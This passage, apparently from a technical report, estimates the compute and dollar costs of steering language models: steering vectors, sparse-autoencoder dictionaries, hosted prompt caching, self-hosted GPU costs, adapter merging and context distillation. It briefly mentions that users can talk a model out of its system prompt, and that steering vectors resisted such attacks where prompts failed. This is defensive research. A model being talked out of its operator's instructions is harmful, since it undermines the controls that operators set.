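FineSteer avoids most of this computation by training on recorded activations, which requires no gradients through the language model. For each training question, it subtracts the activations for a bad answer from those for a good one. It then groups these differences into clusters and uses the average of each cluster as a basic vector. A small network learns to combine the basic vectors and add a small correction, so that the result matches the difference for each question. A separate gate measures how much a request resembles the ones that need steering, and weakens the steering when the resemblance is low.

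AlphaSteer's training time covers only learning when to steer, because Weng and colleagues gave it a ready-made vector for the attacks. The training times therefore don't show that AlphaSteer takes the least compute to derive a vector. AlphaSteer also needed more data than FineSteer to learn when to steer. With 2,000 ordinary requests instead of 12,000, it answered only 60% of the harmless requests, while FineSteer still answered 90%. FineSteer's 113 seconds of training don't include choosing among five steering strengths, which the researchers also had to do and which requires generating answers.

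### Networks that produce vectors on demand

A hypernetwork such as HyperSteer moves the compute needed to derive steering vectors into a single large training run. After that, a hypernetwork as large as the reference model takes about 5 milliseconds to turn a 50-token description of a behaviour into a vector, and nearly all of that time is spent reading the weights.

Training such a network on 1,000 behaviours, with 144 answers of 200 tokens per behaviour and three passes over the data, would take about 2.6 GPU-hours, or $8. This covers running 86 million answer tokens through the frozen language model at 4N operations per token and 22 million description tokens through the hypernetwork at 6N. Generating the 144,000 answers would cost another $288 at the earlier price of $0.002 per answer.

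A hypernetwork would be a poor investment for an operator who wants three behaviours, since averaging costs less than a cent for each. It could suit a service where customers describe the behaviours they want and expect a result at once. But the operator would still have to choose a strength and test the answers, and these steps account for most of the cost.

### Training a sparse autoencoder or downloading one

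A sparse autoencoder for one layer of the reference model, with a dictionary of 65,536 entries, has two matrices of 4,096 × 65,536 numbers, or 537 million weights in total. To train it on 4 billion tokens, running the language model to obtain the activations takes at most 44 GPU-hours, and less for an early layer. Training the autoencoder itself, at 6 operations per weight per token, takes another 9. The total of 53 GPU-hours costs about $160. The same forward passes can supply activations for all 32 layers, so training a dictionary for every layer takes only about 330 GPU-hours, or $1,000.

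For its first public collection, Google used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries with about 16,000 entries, 8 billion for those with about 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion for those with a million, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). A budget of 4 billion tokens therefore seems modest. With 8 billion, the reference dictionary would cost about $320 per layer.

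Storage is the harder problem. At 8 KB per token, 4 billion tokens of activations take up 33 TB for one layer. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B needed about 100 TiB for 8 billion tokens at a single point in the model, and that training one dictionary at full speed required reading more than 1 GiB a second from disk. The reference dictionary would need about the same speed to read 33 TB in 9 hours. Slower disks would leave the GPU idle some of the time and raise the rental cost. A team can avoid storing activations by training on them as the model produces them, but must then rerun the model for each new training run.

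A public collection costs much more than these estimates for one dictionary, because it covers several points in every layer, several sizes and several levels of sparsity. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute for the first Gemma Scope as for training Gemma 2 9B. Since that model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, the 6N rule gives about 45,000 H100 GPU-hours for the collection, or $135,000. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for the second version, about five times as much as for the first. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that such collections remain costly compared with steering vectors.

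An operator who can download a suitable dictionary needs none of this compute. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, including Qwen3-8B with about 64,000 entries per layer. To find a direction for steering, the operator runs texts with and without the behaviour through the model and the dictionary, and picks the entry whose average activity differs most between the two sets. This takes about as much compute as averaging 250 pairs. The Qwen team needed only one faulty text, an English answer in which the model had slipped into Chinese. They ranked the entries by how active they were in that answer, found a very active one for Chinese text, and stopped the mixing by suppressing it. The server needs only the chosen entry's direction, which is an ordinary 8 KB steering vector.

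The dictionary has to match the exact model. Six of the seven Qwen-Scope models are base versions, which have had no training in conversation, but most products use chat versions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. Where only a base dictionary exists, a team can train it further on conversations, as McDougall and colleagues did to make their chat dictionaries. This takes less training than starting from scratch.

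A team that has to train its own dictionary may need far fewer than 4 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on activations from three language models, using 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. Autoencoders trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. More data also did not consistently improve results on a test of whether changing dictionary entries altered one attribute without affecting others. Training the reference dictionary on 500 million tokens would take about 7 GPU-hours and cost $20.

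The reduction in compute below 500 million tokens is less certain. Ghosh and colleagues made the smaller sets by keeping a fraction of the activations from each batch of text, so the language model may have processed much more text than the token counts suggest. A team that runs the model on less text would get less varied activations, and perhaps a worse dictionary.

Dictionaries trained on little data also tend to have different entries each time they are trained. For one kind of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the entries learned from 5 million tokens closely matched an entry in the version trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A team that builds controls on dozens of entries may therefore have to find and test them all again after retraining the dictionary. Grading costs about $0.50 for every eight strengths the team tries on 100 prompts. The differences don't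 matter to an operator who needs only one direction and keeps the file after testing it.

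## The price of a long system prompt on a hosted model

A system prompt costs little to write, but the operator pays for its tokens in every request. On most current hosted models, prompt caching cuts that charge by 90% or more if requests begin with exactly the same text and arrive often enough. An operator whose requests don't meet these conditions can pay more with caching than without it.

### Why only an identical beginning can be reused

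With prompt caching, the provider keeps the prompt's KV cache after answering a request. If a later request begins with the same tokens, the server loads the stored keys and values and starts computing at the first new token. For a 2,000-token prompt, the reference model's keys and values take up 262 MB, compared with about 8 KB for the text. That size probably explains why providers delete the entries after minutes or hours.

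The beginning of the prompt has to be identical because each token's activations contain information from the tokens before it. If the third word changes, every later token has different activations, and so different keys and values. Earlier tokens are unaffected, since no token attends to the ones after it. The server can therefore reuse the keys and values up to the first difference but none after it, even if the next 1,990 tokens are the same.

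According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the customer marks a point in the prompt, called a breakpoint, and the server computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of everything up to it. Changing one character of that text changes the hash. The server stores an entry only at a breakpoint. To find a stored entry for a new request, the server compares the hash at the request's breakpoint with the stored ones and, if none matches, tries up to 19 earlier positions.

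The text before the breakpoint includes more than the system prompt, because Anthropic puts the tool definitions (descriptions of functions the model may call) first, then the system prompt, then the conversation. Different organisations never share cache entries, even if their prompts are identical.

### Current prices and rules

Providers charge one rate for writing a prompt to the cache and a much lower one for reading it back. The table gives both rates as multiples of the standard input price. The figures come from Anthropic's page, OpenAI's caching guide, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and Google's *Context caching*.

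| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 1.25 for 5 minutes, 2 for 1 hour | 1.25 for 30 minutes, 2.5 for 12 hours | 1; on Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen, 1.25 from 12 January 2027 |
| Read | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025 on Fable 5.2 | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 0.1 on Gemini 3, 0.05 on Gemini 4 |
| Minimum length | 512 tokens on the newest models, up to 4,096 on older ones | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens on Gemini 3 |
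| Storage charge | None | None | By the hour, for explicit caches |

Anthropic's five-minute cache lifetime runs from the start of a request, and each read restarts it at no extra charge. If an answer takes four minutes to generate, the next request must start within about a minute of the answer finishing. At OpenAI, a read keeps an entry cached for at least another 30 minutes but doesn't restart the 12-hour period.

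Google offers two kinds of caching. Implicit caching is automatic, and Google passes on any savings but doesn't guarantee them. With explicit caching, the customer creates a cache for a chosen time, one hour by default, and pays for storage. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Google charged $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $4.50 per million tokens for each hour of storage. Each request that used the cache therefore saved $1.80 per million cached tokens, so the cache had to serve at least 2.5 requests an hour (4.50/1.80) to cover its storage, regardless of the prompt's length.

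### The cost of N requests

Let the plain price of processing the prompt once be 1, the write rate w and the read rate r. If the first of N requests writes the prompt and all the others read it, the prompt costs

w + (N − 1)r

Without caching, sending the same system prompt in N requests costs N times the normal input price of the prompt. With caching, the first request writes the prompt to the cache at w times that price. If every later request reads it from the cache at r times that price, the total is w + (N − 1) × r. In OpenAI's example, w = 1.25 and r = 0.1, so ten requests cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price instead of 10.

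Caching is cheaper when N is greater than (w − r)/(1 − r). For a write rate of 1.25, this threshold is between 1 and 2 at all the read rates in the table, so caching saves money from the second request. At the write rates for longer lifetimes, 2 and 2.5, the saving starts at the third.

In practice, some later requests miss the cache and have to write the prompt again. If a share h of the requests read it, the average cost per request is

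(1 − h)w + hr

Caching a prompt costs more than sending it uncached when h, the share of requests that read the cache, is less than (w − 1)/(w − r), where w and r are the prices of writing and reading the cache as multiples of the uncached price. On Sonnet 5.5, this threshold is about 21% with the five-minute cache lifetime and 51% with the one-hour lifetime.

### A monthly bill

Suppose a support assistant on Claude Sonnet 5.5 answers 1 million standalone questions a month. Each request has a system prompt of 2,000 tokens, a question of 200 tokens and an answer of 300 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens, $2.50 per million tokens written to the cache for five minutes and $0.10 per million tokens read from the cache.

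| Item | No caching | Prompt read from cache | Caching that never matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | $4,000 | $200 | $5,000 |
| Questions | $400 | $400 | $500 |
| Answers | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $7,400 | $3,600 | $8,500 |

The middle column leaves out cache writes because they cost so little. A million requests a month is an average of 23 a minute, so the cache entry rarely expires. Each write costs half a cent, so a thousand writes would add only $5.

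The last column shows the effect of turning on Anthropic's automatic caching for this traffic. Automatic caching puts the breakpoint after the last block of the request, which here is the user's question. Since every question is different, no request matches an existing cache entry, and the operator pays the higher rate to write a new one each time. To avoid this, the operator has to put a breakpoint at the end of the system prompt.

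With caching set up correctly, the prompt is less than 6% of the bill. Moving the behaviour out of the prompt could then save at most $200 a month, compared with $4,000 without caching, so any upfront cost would take much longer to recover. Shortening the average answer by 20 tokens would save as much. Input costs four times as much on Fable 5.2 as on Sonnet 5.5, but reading the same prompt a million times costs $400, only twice as much.

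Caching also lowers the price of few-shot prompts. Sixty-four worked examples of 60 tokens each would add $7,680 a month to the Sonnet bill without caching and $384 with it. At the lower price, an operator can choose the number of examples mostly by what works best.

Most assistants hold conversations, and each turn sends the whole history again. Suppose the million requests are 100,000 conversations of ten turns, with questions and answers of the same length as before. Without caching, the input would cost $8,900. If the operator caches the history as well as the system prompt, and users reply within five minutes, it costs about $1,570. Of this, $200 is for the system prompt, and most of the rest is for writing each new question and answer to the cache once. Automatic caching suits this traffic because the history up to the previous question doesn't change. A second breakpoint after the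 system prompt keeps the prompt available in the cache when a user takes longer to reply.

*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, Anthropic, 2026) reports that caching cut spending on Opus 5.5 by about 73% in a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop, with no change in the share of tasks completed. About 93% of the prompt could be cached.

Fine-tuning a hosted model so that it needs no system prompt can raise the bill. Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base model's price for a tuned model outside its global region. On such a regional service, Gemini 3.5 Flash with a 5,000-token prompt and the same single questions and answers costs $4,125 a month if every request reads the prompt from the cache. A tuned model with no system prompt would cost $4,950. In the global region, where Google Cloud charges the same price for tuned and base models, tuning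 would save about $750 a month.

### Why a short prompt can cost more than a long one

The operator pays full price on every request for a prompt that is too short to be cached. A 500-token system prompt is 12 tokens below the minimum for Sonnet 5.5. Over a million requests it costs $1,000, five times as much as the cached 2,000-token prompt. The operator could save money by making it at least 12 tokens longer.

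OpenAI gives a formula for when this pays. Let M be the minimum length and L the length of the original prompt. Without caching, N requests cost N × L. A prompt extended to exactly M tokens costs M(w + (N − 1)r). The two are equal when

L = M(r + (w − r)/N)

At OpenAI's usual rates and 1,024-token minimum, this comes to 102.4 + 1,177.6/N tokens. For Claude Fable 5.2, with M = 512, r = 0.025 and w = 1.25, it is 12.8 + 627.2/N tokens. The table shows the shortest prompt worth extending.

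| Requests per write | OpenAI, reads at 0.1 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 692 tokens | 333 tokens | 327 tokens |
| 10 | 221 tokens | 88 tokens | 76 tokens |
| 100 | 115 tokens | 32 tokens | 20 tokens |
| 1,000 | 104 tokens | 27 tokens | 14 tokens |

On Fable 5.2, a busy service would therefore save money by lengthening a one-sentence prompt to 512 tokens. For a 100-token prompt and a million requests, this would cut the cost from $800 to about $102. N is the number of requests per write, not the monthly total. An internal tool that sends three requests, pauses for an hour and sends three more has N = 3, however long it runs.

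The extra text can change the model's answers, so it should be useful. Worked examples are an obvious choice, and a 150-token instruction on Fable 5.2 leaves room for six of 60 tokens each. OpenAI describes a grading prompt whose designers added labelled examples to keep it just above the minimum and help the model judge consistently. But Martin warns that examples written for an older model can lead a newer one to imitate long reasoning it doesn't need, which adds output tokens at a much higher price. The operator therefore has to test the longer prompt like any other new wording.

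The minimum also matters when an operator changes provider. The 2,000-token prompt in the monthly bill would get no discount on Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Google lists a minimum of 4,096 tokens for that model.

### What breaks a cache

Every response includes token counts that show whether caching worked. Anthropic reports the tokens read from the cache as `cache_read_input_tokens` and the tokens written to it as `cache_creation_input_tokens`, while OpenAI calls them `cached_tokens` and `cache_write_tokens`. Both companies also report `input_tokens`, which is the whole input at OpenAI but only the text after the last cache breakpoint at Anthropic. A cost report that uses Anthropic's `input_tokens` as the total will therefore miss most of a cached prompt.

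Each common mistake leaves a recognisable pattern in these counts.

| Cause | Pattern in the usage figures |
|---|---|
| Prompt shorter than the minimum | Nothing read or written on any request |
| Time or request number near the start | Nothing read and the whole prompt written on every request |
| Breakpoint after a question that changes | Nothing read and the whole input written, unless a question is repeated word for word |
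| Changed tool definition | The whole prompt written once, then normal reads |
| Tool definitions in a random order | Reads and full writes in no regular sequence |
| Gap longer than the lifetime | A full write after each quiet period |
| Many first requests at once | Several full writes within seconds, then normal reads |
| Per-user text near the start | A full write for each user's first request, then reads for that user |

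If the system prompt contains a timestamp, the prompt has to be written to the cache again each time the timestamp changes. Today's date causes one write a day. With a time given to the minute, one request in 23 would have to write the prompt, roughly doubling its monthly cost from $200 to about $410. With a time given to the second, nearly every request would have to write it, and the monthly cost would be almost $5,000. Moving the time to the end of the prompt, after the cache breakpoint, avoids these extra writes.

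Tool definitions come before everything else, so changing one invalidates the cache for the whole prompt. Some programming languages, such as Go and Swift, can put the fields of a structured message in a different order each time, so the text no longer matches the cached version even though the content is the same. Martin notes that the effort setting, which controls how much the model works before it answers, is part of the text ahead of the customer's content. On many models, changing it in the middle of a conversation therefore loses the cache.

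**Long gaps** between requests mainly affect services with little traffic. Suppose an internal tool on Sonnet 5.5 sends a request every ten minutes during an eight-hour day, 48 in all. With the five-minute cache lifetime, every request writes the prompt to the cache, and the day costs 60 times the plain price of processing the prompt once, compared with 48 times without caching. With the one-hour lifetime, the first request writes the prompt and the others read it, so the total falls to 2 + 47 × 0.05 = 4.35 times the plain price. Agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, can have the same problem when a tool takes longer than five minutes to return a result.

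Parallel requests miss the cache because an entry becomes available only when the first response starts. If a team sends Sonnet 5.5 200 questions about a 100,000-token document at the same moment, it may pay to cache the document 200 times, for $50. If the team sends one question, waits for the response to start and then sends the rest, it pays about $2.24. Anthropic and OpenAI also accept a request that fills the cache without generating an answer, which a service can send before its users arrive.

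**Per-user text** at the start of the prompt is the most expensive of these mistakes for a large product. If the system prompt starts with the customer's name, each customer needs a separate cache entry for the 2,000 tokens. With 200,000 customers who each ask five questions in quick succession, the prompt would add $1,160 to the monthly bill instead of $200. If they spread their questions over the month, it would add $5,000. The operator can avoid this by keeping the shared instructions at the start and putting the name after the breakpoint.

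Changes at the provider can also break caching. In July 2026, a customer complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026) about caching in a data-analysis application. Each request began with the same catalogue of about 40,000 tokens and ended with a short question. On GPT-5.5, test requests in this format could read the shared text from the cache. On GPT-5.6, a request with a new question read 0 tokens from the cache and wrote 40,397 to it, while a request that repeated an old question word for word read 40,132.

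OpenAI's support staff replied that this was by design. Earlier models saved cache entries at regular intervals in the prompt, so a later request could match part of it. GPT-5.6 saves one near the latest message, which in this application included the changing question. The catalogue therefore cost 12.5 times as much as it should have, at $6.25 per million tokens for a cache write instead of $0.50 for a read. The customer had estimated ten times, which leaves out GPT-5.6's extra charge for writes. After the customer put an explicit breakpoint at the end of the shared text, requests with new questions reliably read that text from the cache. GPT-5.5 rejects requests that contain the new setting, so an application that uses both models has to send it only to GPT-5.6.

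Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's interface places text from its separate instructions field after the conversation and charges the full input price for it on every request. An operator who keeps a long system prompt in that field pays 20 times the cache-read rate for it. When this happens, the count of ordinary input tokens never falls below the length of the prompt. OpenAI advises putting reusable instructions in a developer message at the start of the input instead.

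A bill can be wrong even when the usage figures are correct. In the Google forum thread *Gemini-3.1-flash-lite* (2026), a developer with a stable system prompt of about 50,000 tokens reported that the caching discount had stopped around 30 June, although responses still showed cached tokens. This is one customer's account, but comparing the usage figures with the invoice each month takes little work.

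### What a cached prompt still costs

A cached prompt takes up as much of the model's context window as an uncached one. A 2,000-token prompt fills only 0.2% of Sonnet 5.5's million-token window, but it can raise the price of a request that is close to a pricing threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for requests with more than 100,000 input tokens, and cached tokens count towards that limit. If a document and a question come to 99,000 tokens, adding a 2,000-token system prompt makes every input and output token five times as expensive.

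Cached tokens can also use up a customer's rate limit, the number of tokens the account may process each minute. OpenAI and Google count them in full, while Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache. Caching therefore gives no extra capacity to a service that is close to its limit at OpenAI.

Caching doesn't lower the price of output, which makes up $3,000 of the remaining $3,600 in the monthly bill. If users can wait, Anthropic's batch service halves the price of both input and output, which saves far more than removing the cached prompt would. Caching makes the answer start sooner but doesn't speed up the rest of it.

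Each new token still attends to the whole prompt, so with 2,000 prompt tokens the reference model reads 262 MB of cache for every token of the answer. A hosted customer pays for this only through the output price, but an operator with its own GPUs gets lower throughput.

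## The cost per request on your own hardware

An operator that runs its own model pays for GPU time instead of tokens, so a control costs the GPU time it adds to each request. Suppose the operator wants the same behaviour on every request to the reference model. It can use a 500-token system prompt, a steering vector at one layer, or a rank-16 LoRA adapter on every layer matrix.

### Memory

Each prompt token takes up 128 KiB of cache (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), so the whole prompt takes up 62.5 MiB. A steering vector takes up 8 KiB, a sixteenth as much as one prompt token.

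An adapter of rank r on a matrix with m inputs and n outputs has r(m + n) numbers. With the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, m + n adds up to 81,920 over the seven matrices of a layer. A rank-16 adapter on all 32 layers therefore has 41.9 million numbers and takes up 84 MB, as much as the cache for 640 prompt tokens.

All requests can use the same vector or adapter, so the server needs only one copy. They can also share the prompt's cache if the software supports it. Suppose each request has a 200-token question and a 300-token answer, so that it fills another 62.5 MiB of cache by the end. An 80 GB H100 has 64 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 980 such requests at once. If each request also keeps its own copy of the prompt's cache, only half as many fit. Prefix caching, which hosted providers sell as prompt caching, avoids this by pointing every request to one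 stored copy, as *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes.

### Arithmetic and memory reads

The 500-token prompt adds 262 million operations to every generated token, about 1.6% of the 16 billion the model does anyway. For each cached token, each query head multiplies its 128 numbers by the token's key and adds up the results, then multiplies the token's value by the resulting weight and adds it to a running total. This takes 512 operations per head, or 524,288 across 32 heads in each of 32 layers. The adapter adds two operations for each of its numbers, a total of 84 million operations, or 0.5%. Steering takes 4,096 additions, about one for every four million operations the model does, if the software has already multiplied the vector by the steering strength.

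But memory reads limit the speed of decode far more than arithmetic does. *Inference Arithmetic* gives the time for one step as

(weights + B × cache per request) ÷ memory bandwidth

where B is the number of requests in the batch. The GPU can read an adapter or a vector once per step for the whole batch, like the weights, but ordinary attention software reads the prompt's keys and values again for each request.

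| Control | Extra operations per token | Extra reads per step, 1 request | Extra reads per step, 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-token prompt | 262 million | 66 MB | 4.2 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter, kept separate | 84 million | 84 MB | 84 MB |
| Steering vector | 4,096 | 8 KB | 8 KB |

With one request at a time, the adapter adds the most data to read of the three methods, equal to only 0.5% of the 16 GB of weights. With 64 requests at once, the prompt adds 26%. The questions and half-written answers average 350 tokens per request and add another 2.9 GB whichever method is used. The prompt therefore lengthens each step from 5.7 to 6.9 milliseconds, and the server generates 18% fewer tokens per second.

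These are minimum times, since no GPU sustains its full advertised read speed. Measurements confirm that attention takes much of the time on a busy server. In *PAT*, Yi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on an A100 with 64 requests at once. Attention during decode took up to 53% of the total time, depending on context length.

### Reading a shared prompt once

Prefix caching doesn't remove the 4.2 GB of reads, because the GPU still reads the one stored copy 64 times per step. Removing the repeated reads requires different attention software.

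Juravsky, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Hydragen*, showed how to do this without changing the result. Attention computes an average of the earlier tokens' values vᵢ, weighted by scores sᵢ for how well their keys match the query:

Σ exp(sᵢ)vᵢ ÷ Σ exp(sᵢ)

Both sums run over all earlier tokens, so the software can compute the part for the shared prompt separately from the part for the rest of the request, then add the parts and divide at the end. For the prompt's part, all 64 requests use the same keys and values and differ only in their queries. The software can therefore stack the 64 queries into a matrix and multiply them by the prompt's keys in one operation, which reads the keys once. It does the same with the values. The software still has to read the keys and values for the rest of each request separately.

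On the reference model, this reduces the prompt's reads from 4.2 GB to 66 MB per step, less than an adapter needs. When Juravsky and colleagues lengthened the shared text from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens on CodeLlama-13b with a large batch, throughput fell by under 15% with this method and by over 90% with the version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, available at the time. The gain is smaller on the reference model, which stores about a sixth as much cache per token. With few requests or short texts, the method makes little difference because reading the weights takes most of the time.

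Yi and colleagues measured the waste on two records of real traffic, one from a chat service and one from agents that use tools. A standard attention program read 4.3 to 8.7 times as much cache as it would have by reading each shared part once. Their program, a plug-in for vLLM, groups requests by the text they share, even when some share only a system prompt and others also share a document. It cut attention time by an average of 53.5% compared with other attention programs.

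The GPU may read less than 4.2 GB from its main memory when requests share one stored copy of the prompt. A GPU also has a smaller, faster memory between its main memory and its arithmetic units (40 MB on an A100). Attention runs one layer at a time, and the 500-token prompt takes up only 2 MB per layer, so some of the repeated reads may come from the faster memory instead. An operator can check by running the same load test with and without the prompt, at peak traffic and with prefix caching on. If the prompt lowers throughput by nearly 18% in this example, the attention software is rereading it from main memory for every request. If throughput barely changes, avoiding the repeated reads would save little.

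### The price of a million requests

The table converts these quantities into rental costs at $3 an hour for an H100 that is always running 64 requests at once. The costs are based on decode running at full memory speed and, as before, prefill running at 40% of the maximum arithmetic speed. Without any control, a request takes 34.5 milliseconds of GPU time, and a million requests cost $29.

| Control | Extra GPU time per request | Extra cost per million requests |
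|---|---|---|
| Prompt, processed again for each request | 26 ms | $22 |
| Prompt with prefix caching | 6 ms | $5 |
| Prompt with prefix caching and shared-prefix attention | 0.2 ms | $0.20 |
| Adapter, kept separate | 0.2 ms | $0.13 |
| Steering vector | Under 0.01 ms | Under $0.01 |

Most of the $22 comes from prefill. Processing 500 tokens takes 20 milliseconds, more than twice as long as processing the user's question. Prefix caching is therefore the first method to try for an operator with a long prompt, since it saves $17 per million requests and requires no new examples or training.

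A steering vector saves at most $5 per million requests compared with a cached prompt, which is about what it cost to grade the answers in the earlier search for a layer and strength. It saves 20 cents compared with a prompt under shared-prefix attention. These figures count only arithmetic and memory traffic. The software that applies a vector or adapter can slow the server by much more than that.

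### Folding a control into the model

An operator who wants the behaviour in every request can build it into the model's weights, and then needs no steering or adapter code.

For a steering vector, this takes one change to a bias. A layer ends by multiplying a list of numbers z by a matrix W and adding the result to the activations h. Steering after that layer gives

h + Wz + αv

which is the same as giving the matrix a bias b = αv. Xu and colleagues write steering in this form too. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) uses the idea to make Llama models more truthful. It shifts the outputs of 48 attention heads, each by a fixed amount. The shifts at one layer add up to a single constant vector, which goes into the bias of the matrix that combines the heads. The researchers released a Llama 2 7B model edited in this way, which anyone can run as an ordinary model.

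(No running cost doesn't mean the best result. In their comparison on the original LLaMA-7B, the intervention raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 43.5%, while a few-shot prompt reached 49.5%. Using both gave 51.4%.)

A constant offset can be stored in a layer's bias, which adds the same numbers every time. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that such an offset can't be absorbed into the weights, but this is correct only for weight matrices, since the product Wz changes whenever the input z does. Llama's layers have no biases, so the operator needs serving software that accepts an added bias.

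Steering that depends on the activations is harder to fold into the weights. One kind that can be folded removes a direction d of length 1 from the activations, replacing h with h − d(dᵀh). If a matrix W writes its output into h, the operator can replace W with W − ddᵀW, so that its output no longer contains d. Doing this to the token table and to every matrix that writes into the activations removes the direction throughout the model. A more general change, which multiplies h by some matrix M at one layer, can't be folded into the weights. As *WAQS* (2026) explains, a layer also passes its input straight through to the next one, and that path has no weights to edit. The server therefore has to multiply by M while it runs. On the reference model, a full M adds 34 million operations per token and 34 MB of reads per step, an increase of only 0.2%.

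Merging an adapter into the weights also removes its running cost. The merge is exact, apart from rounding, because

Wx + B(Ax) = (W + BA)x

The operator computes W + BA once for each matrix. For all the layers of the reference model, the arithmetic takes under a millisecond, and reading and rewriting the weights takes about 10 milliseconds.

Once a control is folded into the weights, the operator can't treat requests differently. A folded vector acts on every token, including the user's question, at one strength. The server can't switch it off for a customer who doesn't want it, weaken it where the answers become incoherent, or apply it only when a gate detects that a request needs it. A team that wants to compare two versions on live traffic has to load two 16 GB models, while a separate vector or adapter would let it run both versions on one. Undoing a merge exactly also requires the original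 weights, because subtracting BA leaves small rounding errors. It therefore makes most sense to test with a separate control and fold it in only when its strength is settled and all traffic needs it.

### How much a prompt costs in a long context

In *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) criticises the habit of calling steering efficient without calculating anything, and argues that a prompt adds almost no overhead when the context is long. According to Wu, a steering prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds less than 0.06% to the arithmetic or the cache when the whole context exceeds 4,000 tokens. The point is important, but the calculation has several errors.

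Wu's formula for the share of a decode step's arithmetic that goes on the prompt is

x(2dₖ + dᵥ) ÷ (4H² + C(2dₖ + dᵥ))

where x is the length of the prompt, C the length of the whole context, H the model's width, and dₖ and dᵥ the sizes of a key and a value. Wu takes H = 4,096 and dₖ = dᵥ = 64, as for "a typical 7-B parameter model". But 64 numbers fit a single attention head. A model of that width has many heads, and the reference model does 16,384 operations per layer for each cached token instead of Wu's 192. The term 4H² is also too small, because it leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer, although Wu's text says correctly that this part dominates. The reference model does 436 million operations per layer before attending to anything, and 4H² is 67 million. These errors work in opposite directions, but the first is much larger.

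The published numbers don't match the formula either. For a 400-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, the formula gives 0.11%, while Wu's table gives 0.06% and Wu's text gives 0.001%. The last column below uses 524,288 operations per cached token and 16 billion operations for the rest of the model.

| Whole context, with a 400-token prompt | Wu's formula | Wu's table | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
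| 512 tokens | 0.11% | 1.56% | 1.3% |
| 4,096 tokens | 0.11% | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| 16,384 tokens | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.9% |

The error in the cache figure is larger. A prompt of x tokens takes up x/C of a cache of C tokens, so a 400-token prompt takes up 9.8% of a 4,096-token cache and 2.4% of a 16,384-token cache.

Wu's conclusion survives these corrections for long contexts, for a reason that doesn't depend on the constants. Let W be the size of the weights and k the cache per token. With B requests, the prompt's share of the memory reads is

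Bxk ÷ (W + BCk)

which is always less than x/C. However busy the server is, a prompt that makes up 2% of the context can't take more than 2% of the reads. With 64 requests at 4,096 tokens, the 400-token prompt accounts for 6.7% of the reads. At 16,384 tokens, an H100 has room for only about 29 requests, and the share is 1.9%. A few percent is small but more than Wu's figures suggest, and "negligible" is a fair description only for contexts much longer than 4,000 tokens.

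Wu argues that steering can be more reliable than prompting, because users can talk a model out of its system prompt, and a vector trained to suppress a behaviour resisted such attacks when a prompt failed. An operator who accepts this argument can justify steering without showing that it saves money.

### Whether the saved tokens matter

One sceptic of activation steering doubts that saving prompt tokens is ever worth much, because an operator can train the prompt into the model. In context distillation, the model answers a set of questions with the prompt, and the operator trains it to give the same answers without the prompt. On the reference model, generating 1,000 such answers costs a few cents, and training an adapter on them costs about ten cents. Once the operator merges the adapter into the model, the behaviour adds nothing to the cost of a request, so if this works, a steering vector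 is no cheaper to run.

Prompt tokens matter to a service with short contexts, a small model and a very large number of requests. In a short context, the prompt can account for most of the computation. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost for Llama 2 7B and the steering prompts in their experiments, which average about 100 tokens. Such a prompt makes up 84% of the arithmetic in prefill when it precedes a 20-token instruction, but only 0.8% when it precedes 16,000 tokens.

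Model size matters because the weights grow much faster than the cache. The three Llama 3 models all have eight key-value heads, so the larger ones need more cache per token only because they have more layers.

| Model | Cache for a 500-token prompt | Reads for 64 requests, relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66 MB | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 164 MB | 7% |
| Llama 3 405B | 258 MB | 2% |

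The cached 500-token prompt adds little to the cost of each request, but at a billion requests a month it accounts for about $5,000 of a total of about $34,000 on the reference model, enough for the saving to be worth an engineer's time.

But the reply supports any method that removes the prompt's cost, not just steering. Prefix caching removes nearly all of the prefill work that Bao and colleagues count. Shared-prefix attention would reduce the $5,000 to about $200 without changing the model's behaviour, so it would need no new quality tests. Distillation removes the remaining $200 too, but it needs tests for the unwanted changes that training can cause. Steering is the best choice here only when the vector controls the behaviour as well as the prompt did, and the operator either can't change the attention software or wants to adjust the steering strength while the server runs.

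### Steering methods that cost more than a vector

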